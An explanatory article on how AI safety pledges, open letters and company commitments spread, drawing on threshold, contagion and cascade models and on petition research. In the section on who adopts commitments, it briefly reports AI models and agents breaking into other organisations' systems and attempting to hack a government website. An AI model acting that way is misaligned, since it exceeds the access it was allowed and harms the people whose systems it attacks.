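# How safety commitments, pledges and open letters spread among AI developers and researchers

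## What safety commitments are and what it means for them to spread

Safety commitments in artificial intelligence are public statements in which companies or individuals promise to take precautions with the technology, or ask others to. Some are a single sentence with names beneath it, and others are company policies that run to many pages. In January 2015, computer scientists signed an early one that asked their own field for more research on keeping AI systems beneficial. By the end of 2026, six large companies had signed an accord with the White House, more than a thousand AI company employees had asked the US government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of progress, and one company, Anthropic, had put off training its next model.

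Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most initiatives for managing AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. Where no law compels developers, it matters a good deal whether one company's pledge leads another to make one, and whether researchers who sign an open letter lead their colleagues to sign it too.

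### Four kinds of commitment

Individuals sign an open letter in their own names, usually to ask somebody else to act. Signing takes a minute, but it can damage a signer's reputation or displease their employer. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed by employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not promise to slow down their own work.

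In a joint company pledge, several firms promise the same conduct, often at a government's invitation. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a recent example. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its terms as voluntary and name six signers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. How much such a pledge constrains a company depends on how precise the terms are and whether anyone checks compliance.

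A safety framework is a policy, published by a single company, that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. People in the field often call its contents "if-then" commitments: if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company takes certain steps before going further. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Writing a framework takes fairly little effort, and the harder part comes when a model reaches one of the thresholds and the company has to act. Several developers faced a situation of this kind in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards.

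A costly commitment requires its adopter to give up time, money, market position, a job or control over information. A pause is the clearest example. Anthropic announced one on 30 November 2026 (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). According to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026), the company moved pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. It also committed to waiting 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September. The company said it did so despite the competitive disadvantage, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

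Outside access and protection for employees are safety commitments too, although neither stops any work. A company that admits an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access, lets an outsider see failures it could otherwise have kept private. A company that promises not to punish employees who speak out has less power over what the public learns. In both cases the company mainly gives up control over information, and it cannot know in advance how much it will lose.

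These kinds overlap. A framework can contain a demanding commitment, such as a promise to stop training under a stated condition. A text that looks like an open letter, with thousands of individual signatures, can be a pledge about the signers' own conduct. The main criteria for sorting them are who has to act afterwards and how much they must give up.

### Adoption, compliance, weakening and withdrawal

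Adoption means signing or announcing a commitment, whether or not the adopter then keeps it. Compliance means doing what the commitment requires. Weakening means changing a commitment so that it requires less. For example, a company that promised to stop training at some threshold, and now promises only to consider stopping, has weakened its commitment but still has one. Withdrawal means openly abandoning a commitment. Decoupling, a term from the study of organisations, means publicly adopting a policy while practice stays largely the same.

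Of these, adoption is the easiest to observe because it comes with a name and a date. Compliance mostly happens inside a company, so outsiders may learn of it late or never.

The White House accord illustrates why a count of signatures measures only adoption. Members of the Trump administration's AI task force met the six signatory companies on 3 December 2026, 65 days after the signing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines they set. By 31 December, the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and each "will aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The count was six both at the signing and at the December meeting, and it could not show whether a company already had an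 auditor at work or had not begun to look for one. This is not evidence of bad faith, since none of the deadlines had passed.

Compliance is hardly an issue for many open letters. Someone who signs a request for a government ban, for example, has not promised to do anything, so there is no later conduct to check against the signature. Such letters can still matter, but through their effect on other people.

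A commitment spreads in the loose sense whenever the number of adopters grows. It spreads in the strict sense when some adopt it because others did, whether they saw the names, copied the policy, or responded to a rival. The number of adopters rises in both cases. The difference matters most after a common shock, an event that moves many people at once. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that in October 2026, 463 AI experts from 34 countries signed a letter urging developers to keep AI models with hacking abilities physically or logically cut off from outside networks by default. The signers cited a series of security failures as their reason. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each acknowledged, between July and September, that their models had broken into other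 organisations' systems. An expert who had followed that news might well have signed even if nobody else had. Others may have signed because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, had done so. We can't tell from the total of 463 how much each reason contributed.

### Who adopts, and who presses them

There are few frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI account for most of the American ones, so a pledge can reach nearly all of them quickly. Their employees are a separate group of adopters with their own interests and inside knowledge, and they can sign letters that their employers have not endorsed. Academic researchers sign more freely because their jobs seldom depend on an AI company's goodwill, although many of the best-known have also worked at one.

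Campaign groups do much of the organising. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, has helped organise several of the best-known letters and lists their signers on its website. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, and the Center for AI Safety publishes the newsletter in which Hiscott and Hendrycks described the accord.

Outside evaluators test companies' models and sometimes report behavior that is awkward for a developer. KTVU cites one evaluator, Transluce, on attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website in September 2026. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but it noted that the tactics matched earlier activity by OpenAI's agents. Governments can bring companies together, as they did at summits in Bletchley Park (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024) and Paris (February 2025), and at the White House in 2026.

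Investors have a stake in safety commitments because delaying training costs money. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. It announced its training delay eleven days later.

Developers describe themselves as racing because each expects a company or country that slows down alone to lose ground to one that does not. *Pacing the Frontier* describes "intense competitive pressure" on both companies and countries, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said even as he announced the delay that authoritarian states must not build AI first. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, defends commercial competition as a source of progress and a guard against concentrated power. But OpenAI also wants shared safety standards so that more cautious developers do not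 end up "at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

### The letters of 2015 and the pledge of 2018

The research-priorities letter of January 2015 asked very little of anyone. Its signers said that AI was progressing steadily and would have a growing effect on society. They recommended more research on making capable systems "robust and beneficial", and listed possible topics from computer security to law and economics. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, including the three founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, and the president of the main American scientific society for AI. That society's magazine later printed the text as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial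 Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note saying that nearly 7,000 people had signed.

The web version, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), had 11,251 signatures by September 2026. Its prominent signatories form a very broad coalition, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned of disaster from AI, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Signing this mild text was a poor guide to what a signatory would accept later. LeCun did not sign the October 2026 letter. *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that he regarded the incidents behind that letter as engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat.

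The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) was more pointed, calling for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets "beyond meaningful human control". Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, both professors of AI, presented it at a research conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. The letter argued that nuclear weapons need rare materials, whereas autonomous weapons would be cheap to mass-produce, so once a major power started an arms race they would spread to every other power and then to the black market. It also appealed to professional self-interest, arguing that most AI researchers have no wish to build weapons and that colleagues who did could provoke a public backlash against the whole field.

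Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other signers at the launch. A copy of the letter from Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives a later total of 20,171 signers. Only 2,981 of them, about 15 percent, were researchers in the field, so a large total can overstate how many experts signed a letter.

Campaigners then moved from asking governments to act to binding themselves. In 2017, more than 100 roboticists and AI researchers had urged the United Nations to keep strict oversight of autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2018). On 18 July 2018, at a conference in Stockholm, the Future of Life Institute announced a pledge. The signers still called for international law, but since there was none, they promised that they would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons.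 Conn (2018) reports in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* that over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed at launch. She also notes that the pledge did not cover drones under human control or systems that only defend against other weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* was a real restriction for some adopters, such as Google DeepMind, which signed as an organisation, and Jeff Dean, then head of AI research at Google, who signed as an individual. But the list of organisations also includes the Sisters of St. Francis and a firm of architects, which gave up nothing by promising not to build such weapons. At least two companies are listed twice, and the total includes all of these entries.

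### Timeline

The "published" dates on the Future of Life Institute's website do not match when its letters launched. The site dates the research-priorities letter to October 2015 and the weapons letter to February 2016, months after each appeared. Signature counts also change, since most letters stay open for new names. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the launch-day count for *Pacing the Frontier*, which had gained 37 more names a day later. The letters with the most signatures were open to the public. The institute's site listed 31,810 names for its 2023 letter on pausing AI experiments and 134,015 for its 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

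| Date | Commitment | Kind | Adopters at launch, with any later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2015 | Research-priorities letter | Open letter | Over 70; 11,251 by September 2026 |
| 28 July 2015 | Autonomous-weapons letter | Open letter | Over 12,700; 34,378 by May 2026 |
| 18 July 2018 | Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge | Pledge | Over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals |
| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | Open letter | 31,810 by May 2026 |
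| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk | Open letter | Several hundred researchers and executives |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Joint company pledge | Seven companies; eight more in September 2023 |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Joint company pledge | 16 companies |
| June 2024 | *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | Open letter | 13 current and former employees |
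| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Open letter | 134,015 by September 2026 |
| 28 July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Open letter | 1,134 employees; 1,171 by 29 July |
| September 2026 | Promises to admit embedded evaluators | Costly commitment | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Joint company pledge | Six companies |
| October 2026 | Letter on isolating AI models with hacking abilities | Open letter | 463 experts |
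| 30 November 2026 | Delay in training the next Claude model | Costly commitment | Anthropic |

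## How seeing others sign changes who signs

Some people will sign a letter regardless of who else has signed it, while others wait until it has enough names. The final number of signatures depends on how many people there are of each kind and whether there are enough early signers to bring in the cautious ones. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard account of this process, which explains how two groups with almost the same opinions can produce very different numbers of signatures.

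### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does. This is the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person. His main example was a riot, where a bigger crowd lowers each rioter's risk of arrest, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice whose benefits or drawbacks depend on how many others make it. Signing a letter is often such a choice, since an employer can single out the first signer more easily than the hundredth.

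Suppose 100 researchers are considering a letter and can all see who has signed. Each has a threshold, which is the number of names they need to see before they will sign. One researcher has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The researcher with threshold 0 signs first, which is enough for the one with threshold 1. Those two names are enough for the researcher with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

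If a single threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first researcher still signs, but nobody left will sign after seeing just one name, so signing stops there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of signatures falls from 100 to 1. An observer might conclude that the first group was full of alarmed researchers and the second had a single outlier, although the groups differ only by one signature in one person's threshold. If an organiser persuades any one of the other 99 to sign early, signing resumes and reaches everyone.

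Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have signed by time t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and signing stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried a more realistic, bell-shaped distribution of thresholds, with an average of 25 in a group of 100. When the thresholds were close together, at most about six people acted. When their standard deviation rose above about 12.2, the final number jumped to nearly 100, because enough people had very low thresholds to set off the rest.

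Chance also affects how many people sign. Granovetter calculated that if groups of 100 form at random from a large population whose thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99 percent, about half of the groups will end with one participant or none. Some contain nobody with a threshold of zero, and others have a first mover but nobody ready to go second. The same letter could therefore succeed at one laboratory and fail at another even if the staff at both hold the same views on average.

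How many others must sign before a person will sign, their threshold, depends on more than whether they agree with the letter. A researcher on a temporary contract may agree with every word and still wait for 50 names, while a tenured professor who only half agrees might sign at once. Granovetter similarly expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with it. A letter can therefore have few signatures even when many people agree with it, especially if they hide their views from colleagues.

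The model's extreme sensitivity depends partly on its assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups of 100 with bell-shaped thresholds at Granovetter's critical point. With strict thresholds, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the others failed. When people could occasionally act too early or fail to act, with an average error rate of about 3 percent, every group reached 100 percent participation within 25 steps, because eventually somebody acted early and raised participation to the next person's threshold. In groups of ten, however, the outcomes stayed almost as scattered as before. An employee letter with thousands of possible signers resembles the large groups, while a pledge open to half a dozen frontier developers is more like the small ones, and one company's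 idiosyncrasy may determine how far it spreads.

### Why one contact may not be enough

News of a letter can spread differently from willingness to sign it. A researcher can learn that the letter exists from one colleague's message. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call this a simple contagion, in which contact with a single source is enough. In a complex contagion, a person needs contact with at least two sources before acting.

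Hearing from one person repeatedly is different from hearing from several people. If each message has a probability P of succeeding, the chance that at least one of E messages succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)^E. With P at 10 percent, ten messages have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, even if they all come from the same person. But if the contagion is complex, meaning that people need to hear from several sources before they sign, ten reminders from one colleague still count as one source.

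Centola and Macy give four reasons why people want several sources before they do something demanding, risky or controversial. Each participant may make it easier or more worthwhile for the next person to take part. Independent confirmation makes a claim more credible; doctors, for example, hesitated to adopt new treatments until they saw colleagues using them. Having several participants among one's friends makes an act seem legitimate instead of deviant. Finally, excitement or anger builds when people are together. The first three reasons apply readily to a letter that could get a signer fired. It is easier to believe that one colleague who signed is reckless or misinformed than that four are. By the same reasoning, a mild appeal for more research can spread by simple contagion, because signers have little to fear.

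An acquaintance at a rival laboratory can pass on news of a letter, but signing may be a complex contagion, meaning a behaviour that people adopt only after several of their contacts have. Centola and Macy's simulations suggest that a single link between two groups is not enough to spread such a behaviour, and that several people in one group have to know several people in the other. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) adds some randomness to individual decisions and concludes instead that anyone who wants a behaviour to spread should encourage links between distant groups. Neither result comes from observing letters, so it is an open question whether a few friendships between companies can spread a letter that is risky to sign.

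### When a signature stops carrying information

People may also sign because they take earlier signatures as evidence that the letter is right. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can lead people to the wrong conclusion even if everyone reasons well.

Signatures can set off an informational cascade, in which people's decisions no longer depend on what they privately know. In a simple model, researchers decide in turn whether to endorse a technical claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each forms a private judgement, with the same better-than-even chance of being right, and sees what earlier researchers decided but not why. The first follows her own judgement. If she signs, the second infers that she judged the claim to be true. He signs if he agrees and tosses a coin if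 he disagrees, because the two judgements then cancel out. If both sign, the third signs even if her own judgement is unfavourable, because the two signatures outweigh it. The fourth knows that the third would have signed in any case, so he learns nothing from her signature and is in the same position as she was. He therefore signs whatever his own judgement, and so does everyone after him.

Refusals can cascade in the same way. If each person's judgement is right 70 percent of the time, the paper's formulas imply that a cascade has started after two people in 79 percent of cases, and that about one cascade in four settles on the wrong answer. The hundredth signature in a cascade adds no information beyond what the first two revealed. A majority vote among 100 researchers with independent, equally accurate judgements would almost never be wrong.

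Unlike the people in this model, signers of real letters can read the argument, talk to one another and publish their reasons, so private knowledge spreads. People in the model can also see who refused, which a signatory list doesn't show. Two hundred signatures are stronger evidence of agreement if organisers approached 300 experts than if they approached 30,000. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of thirty years of research, found that watching others can pool knowledge efficiently but can also block learning altogether. Late signatures therefore shouldn't be dismissed as a class, and they count for more when the signer has relevant expertise and gives a reason of their own.

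Support should also be sturdier when people sign because a crowd protects them than when they sign in a cascade. Each new name adds to the crowd's protection, which strengthens support. A cascade rests on very little information however long it gets, so modest contrary news can reverse it. A letter whose supporters fall silent after one critical article looks more like a cascade.

### Experiments and petitions

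The best-known laboratory evidence for a tipping point comes from a study of naming conventions rather than open letters. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired players at random and showed both the same photograph of a face. They won money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they did not. After a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. The confederates made up about 15 to 35 percent of the players, depending on the group. They failed to displace the established name when their share was below roughly 25 percent and succeeded when it was at or above that level.

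The experiment gives causal evidence that a minority can overturn a settled practice, and that its success can depend on a small difference in its size. It does not show that a quarter of a laboratory's staff can bring the rest round to a safety letter. The players were paid to match their partners and had no stake in either name, so it made sense to switch once enough partners had. A researcher who thinks a letter is mistaken, or who fears for their visa, has reasons to hold out that the players lacked. The experimenters' model also puts the tipping point elsewhere if players remember more or fewer past rounds.

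Online petitions are more like open letters, and studies of them cover far more people. Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street*, tracked 8,326 petitions to the British government daily from February 2009 to March 2011. Only 534, or 6 percent, reached the 500 signatures needed for an official response. Of these, 230 did so on the day they opened, and 31 took longer than a month. The median time was two days.

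On the site that replaced it, the government promised a response at 10,000 signatures and made petitions with 100,000 eligible for a parliamentary debate. Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013), in *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, tracked signatures on 19,789 petitions there, hour by hour, for 18 months. Half got only one signature, 0.7 percent reached 10,000 and 0.1 percent reached 100,000. Petitions that had 100,000 signatures after three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours.

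Yasseri and colleagues fitted a model to these data in which existing signatures bring in new ones at a rate that depends on the petition's own appeal and on a factor that is the same for every petition on the site and shrinks with time since the petition's launch. That factor fell to 0.1 percent after ten hours, and a petition's outcome was practically settled after a day.

This pattern fits poorly with the usual threshold model, in which a few committed people join first, numbers build slowly, and growth takes off at a critical mass. The researchers found no slow start in successful petitions, even when they looked hour by hour. They suggest that signing was so easy, particularly as the site did not display signers' names, that many people would sign even if almost no one else had. The organiser's main difficulty was reaching them while the petition was fresh. About half of the site's visitors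 arrived from Facebook or Twitter, where a link soon drops out of sight.

A strong first day does not show that people copied one another, though. An appealing petition would do well on its first day and on later ones even if no signer ever saw the count. Separating appeal from copying requires varying what people see. In *Social information and political participation on the internet*, Margetts, John and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned people to see different numbers of previous participants, or no number, before they chose whether to sign petitions and donate money. According to Hale (2017), the effect varied with the number displayed and was strongest above one million.

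In *How digital design shapes political participation*, Hale, John and colleagues (2018) studied what happened when the British government added a list of trending petitions to the homepage of its live petition site. The total number of signatures did not rise, but the most popular petitions gained signatures at the expense of others. Seeing which petitions were popular seems to have redirected people who had already come to sign something.

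A high signature count can also lead people to think that their own signature is no longer needed. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) found that the distribution of signatures on petitions from the 2015–2017 parliament changed at both official targets, 10,000 and 100,000 signatures. People may have felt that a petition had already succeeded once it reached a target, or its creators may have stopped campaigning. Most open letters on AI have no official target, so there is no obvious point at which people would stop signing.

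### What changes in a small profession

The strongest effect in the experiment by Margetts and colleagues came from counts above one million, which a letter restricted to AI company employees cannot reach. AI researchers are a much smaller pool than British petitioners, and many of them know one another, so which names are on the list probably matters more than how many. Researchers can check whether a supervisor, a former co-author or the people at the next desk have signed, instead of seeing only an anonymous total as petition signers do.

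Granovetter's model can take this into account by giving friends more weight. Suppose a researcher will sign once half of a group of 100 has signed, and so far 48 have. She knows 20 of the 100, and 15 of those 20 have signed. If each friend counts double, she in effect sees 63 signers out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and signs. The same weighting can hold people back, since a researcher whose friends have all declined sees less support than there is. In the group with thresholds from 0 to 99, the chain had reached everyone because everybody watched everybody else equally. When Granovetter and his colleagues simulated friendships in that group, the chain usually stopped at one person.

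The timing also differs, because organisers of professional letters often collect names privately before they publish. The launch-day total therefore hides the period in which most of the influence may have taken place. If the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* gathered its launch names in advance, the published list can have swayed at most the 37 people who joined over the next day. The earlier signatories may have influenced one another through private conversations or a draft list that outsiders never saw. Since signing under one's own name can be risky, the slow build-up that was missing from the petitions may well return. Yasseri and colleagues doubted it only for settings where taking part requires little effort or risk and the pool of participants is very large.

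### Telling influence from a common cause

Granovetter accepted that a threshold model is of little use when nearly everyone would act, or refuse to act, regardless of what others do. His example, borrowed from Max Weber, was people in a street who open their umbrellas at about the same time when it starts to rain, without copying one another. Similarly, the experts who signed the October 2026 letter on isolating AI models with hacking abilities did so after months of security failures, and nearly all of them may have been willing to sign regardless of who else did.

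Signatures may cluster for at least three reasons. Colleagues may influence one another. They may be alike to begin with, because people who worry about AI tend to befriend each other and work in the same places. Or they may have responded to the same event, such as a security failure at their own company. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) shows why survey data on groups often cannot separate these explanations. Manski called this the reflection problem, because someone who sees a person and their mirror image move together cannot tell from the movements alone which causes which.

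A simplified version of his argument takes a few lines. Let s be a researcher's likelihood of signing, x her own concern about AI, S the share of her laboratory that signs, and X the laboratory's average concern. Suppose that

s = a + bS + cX + dx.

Here b measures the influence of colleagues' signatures, and c measures the effect of working among worried people whether or not they sign. Averaging over the laboratory gives S = a + bS + (c + d)X, so S = (a + (c + d)X) / (1 − b). The share that signs, S, is completely determined by the average concern, X. Laboratories with more worried staff will have more signers, but we cannot tell from the data how much of this comes through b and how much through c. A shared event makes the two even harder to separate, because it can raise a in some laboratories and not in others.

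Knowing who signed first does not show whether one signer influenced another. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2011) examines networks in which researchers can see both the friendships and the order of events. Suppose two engineers became friends because both distrust their company's leadership. One signs on Monday, and the other, who is slower to answer email, signs on Tuesday. Monday's signature predicts Tuesday's, though neither engineer influenced the other. Adjusting for age, job and employer does not remove this false appearance of influence unless those records capture the distrust that led to both the friendship and the signatures.

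The order in which people signed does not reveal their thresholds, meaning how many others had to sign before each of them would. Granovetter proposed using the number of earlier adopters as an estimate of each person's threshold, but acknowledged that this is circular. The estimates are informative only if they predict something new. In a test he cites, David Dozier used records of when women in 18 Korean villages adopted family planning to predict its spread in five others. The threshold method beat ordinary statistical prediction only when personal characteristics explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds, and some of those characteristics could not have been measured before the women adopted.

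Organisers of letters could collect much better data than they usually publish, most usefully by randomly varying what invitees see. An organiser could send everyone the same text on the same day, show the current signatories to a random half, and compare how many in each half sign. News and prior opinions would be the same on average in both groups, so a difference in signing rates would reflect the list. Inviting people in random order would also help, because chance would then give some people several colleagues who had already signed. To test for complex contagion, organisers could compare invitees who see one familiar name with those who see three.

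Without an experiment, a researcher would want to know who was invited and declined, when each person first saw the text, who knew whom before the letter existed, and what each person thought before seeing it. If signing rises after a news event, and rises equally among people who could and could not see the list of signatories, the news is the more likely cause. If it rises mainly among people whose close colleagues have just signed, influence becomes more plausible, although the colleagues may simply have been alike in ways the researcher did not measure.

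These statistical comparisons have little power for company pledges because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Dated internal documents would be more useful. Imitation is less likely if a company drafted its policy before a rival's announcement, and more likely if minutes show that its directors discussed the announcement before they voted.

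## How wording and first signers shape public letters

The organiser of an open letter can ask for something specific or write a text that almost anyone worried about AI could sign. Specific demands reveal more about the signers' views and commit them to more, but each added claim gives some people a reason to refuse, so a short, broad letter attracts more signatures.

Suppose an expert has a 90 percent chance of agreeing with each claim in a letter, independently of the others, and signs only if she agrees with all of them. She would have a 90 percent chance of signing a letter with one claim, but only a 35 percent chance of signing one with ten. Real opinions on related claims tend to be correlated, so the drop is smaller in practice. Many people also sign letters they only partly agree with, which helps the organiser but makes the signatures harder to interpret.

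### Three letters compared

The pause letter of March 2023 was long, at about 600 words, and demanding. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm. On 29 March, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported the first count of signatories.

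Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, without specifying who must act or by when. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that he kept it brief to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers at launch, and TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* later reported more than 500.

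The Future of Life Institute adopted the short form itself in October 2025. Its 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute seems to have borrowed wording as well as length from the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. Both organisations introduce a "succinct statement" meant to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures who" hold a certain view, and a match that long is unlikely to be chance.

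| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words | 30 words |
| Demand | Six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 | No specific action | Prohibition until two conditions are met |
| Prominent signers | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry |
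| Signatures | Over 1,100 at launch; 31,810 later | Over 350 at launch; over 500 later | Over 800 public figures at launch; 134,015 later |
| Notable refusals or absences | Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender | Meta's leaders | No head of a frontier developer among the notable signers announced at launch |

The signature totals do not show which text people found easiest to accept, because the extinction statement, unlike the other two, was mainly for experts and public figures. At one point the superintelligence statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

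People who had the chance to sign more than one letter are better evidence of how wording matters. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reports that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed the extinction statement. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and then signed a sentence with no technical detail. His positions may be consistent, since a request for specific action needs more detail than a statement of priorities. But only the first text asked his company to stop work. Two months of news about AI also separated the two texts, so wording may not explain the whole change.

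The superintelligence statement helps to separate the effect of a statement's length from the effect of what it demands. It is nearly as short as the extinction statement, but *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the web version of the launch announcement, names no notable signer who runs a frontier developer. Many frontier developers have said that they aim to build superintelligence. Brevity was evidently not enough to win over their chief executives when the text opposed their plans.

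Short texts also let signers interpret the same words differently. In the launch announcement, Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the same document that experts want to ban superintelligence. The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough.

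### Signing without agreeing

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses they could find, along with nearly every early signer connected with MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. They wrote the study for a course, and it was not peer-reviewed.

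Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, said he did not believe any signer expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". An anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, said nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that he signed because on average it matched his beliefs.

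Most did not share the letter's fears of catastrophe either. They talked about misinformation, lost jobs, scams, people becoming attached to chatbots, and the power of a few companies. They used the letter to bring these concerns to the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would not make a difference but regulators would.

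If people sign a letter when they agree with it on balance, as Rosman did, we therefore can't tell from their signatures which of its claims they accept. We can infer only that they thought the letter would do some good and were willing to be associated with it. We can't use the number of names on the pause letter to count the people who wanted a pause, still less those who expect extinction.

A one-sentence text such as the extinction statement largely avoids this problem because it makes only one point. Signing it is better evidence that someone believes the risk deserves serious attention, although signers may disagree widely about how likely extinction is and what to do about it.

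The study has weaknesses besides its size. Signers who answer emails from students may differ from those who don't, and the first hundred signers were mostly experts, unlike the thousands of members of the public who followed. Most of the interviews took place about a month after the letter came out. No laboratory had paused by then, so signers who had privately hoped for a pause may have been readier to say they never expected one. Still, signers had little to gain from admitting that they disagreed with a letter they had signed, so those admissions are fairly credible.

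### Recruiting the first names

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that its staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Everyone else first saw the text when asked to sign it. According to Struckman and Kupiec, the institute personally recruited hundreds of signatories from research and industry before publication. In terms of the threshold model, cautious people therefore saw a long list of signatories from the start.

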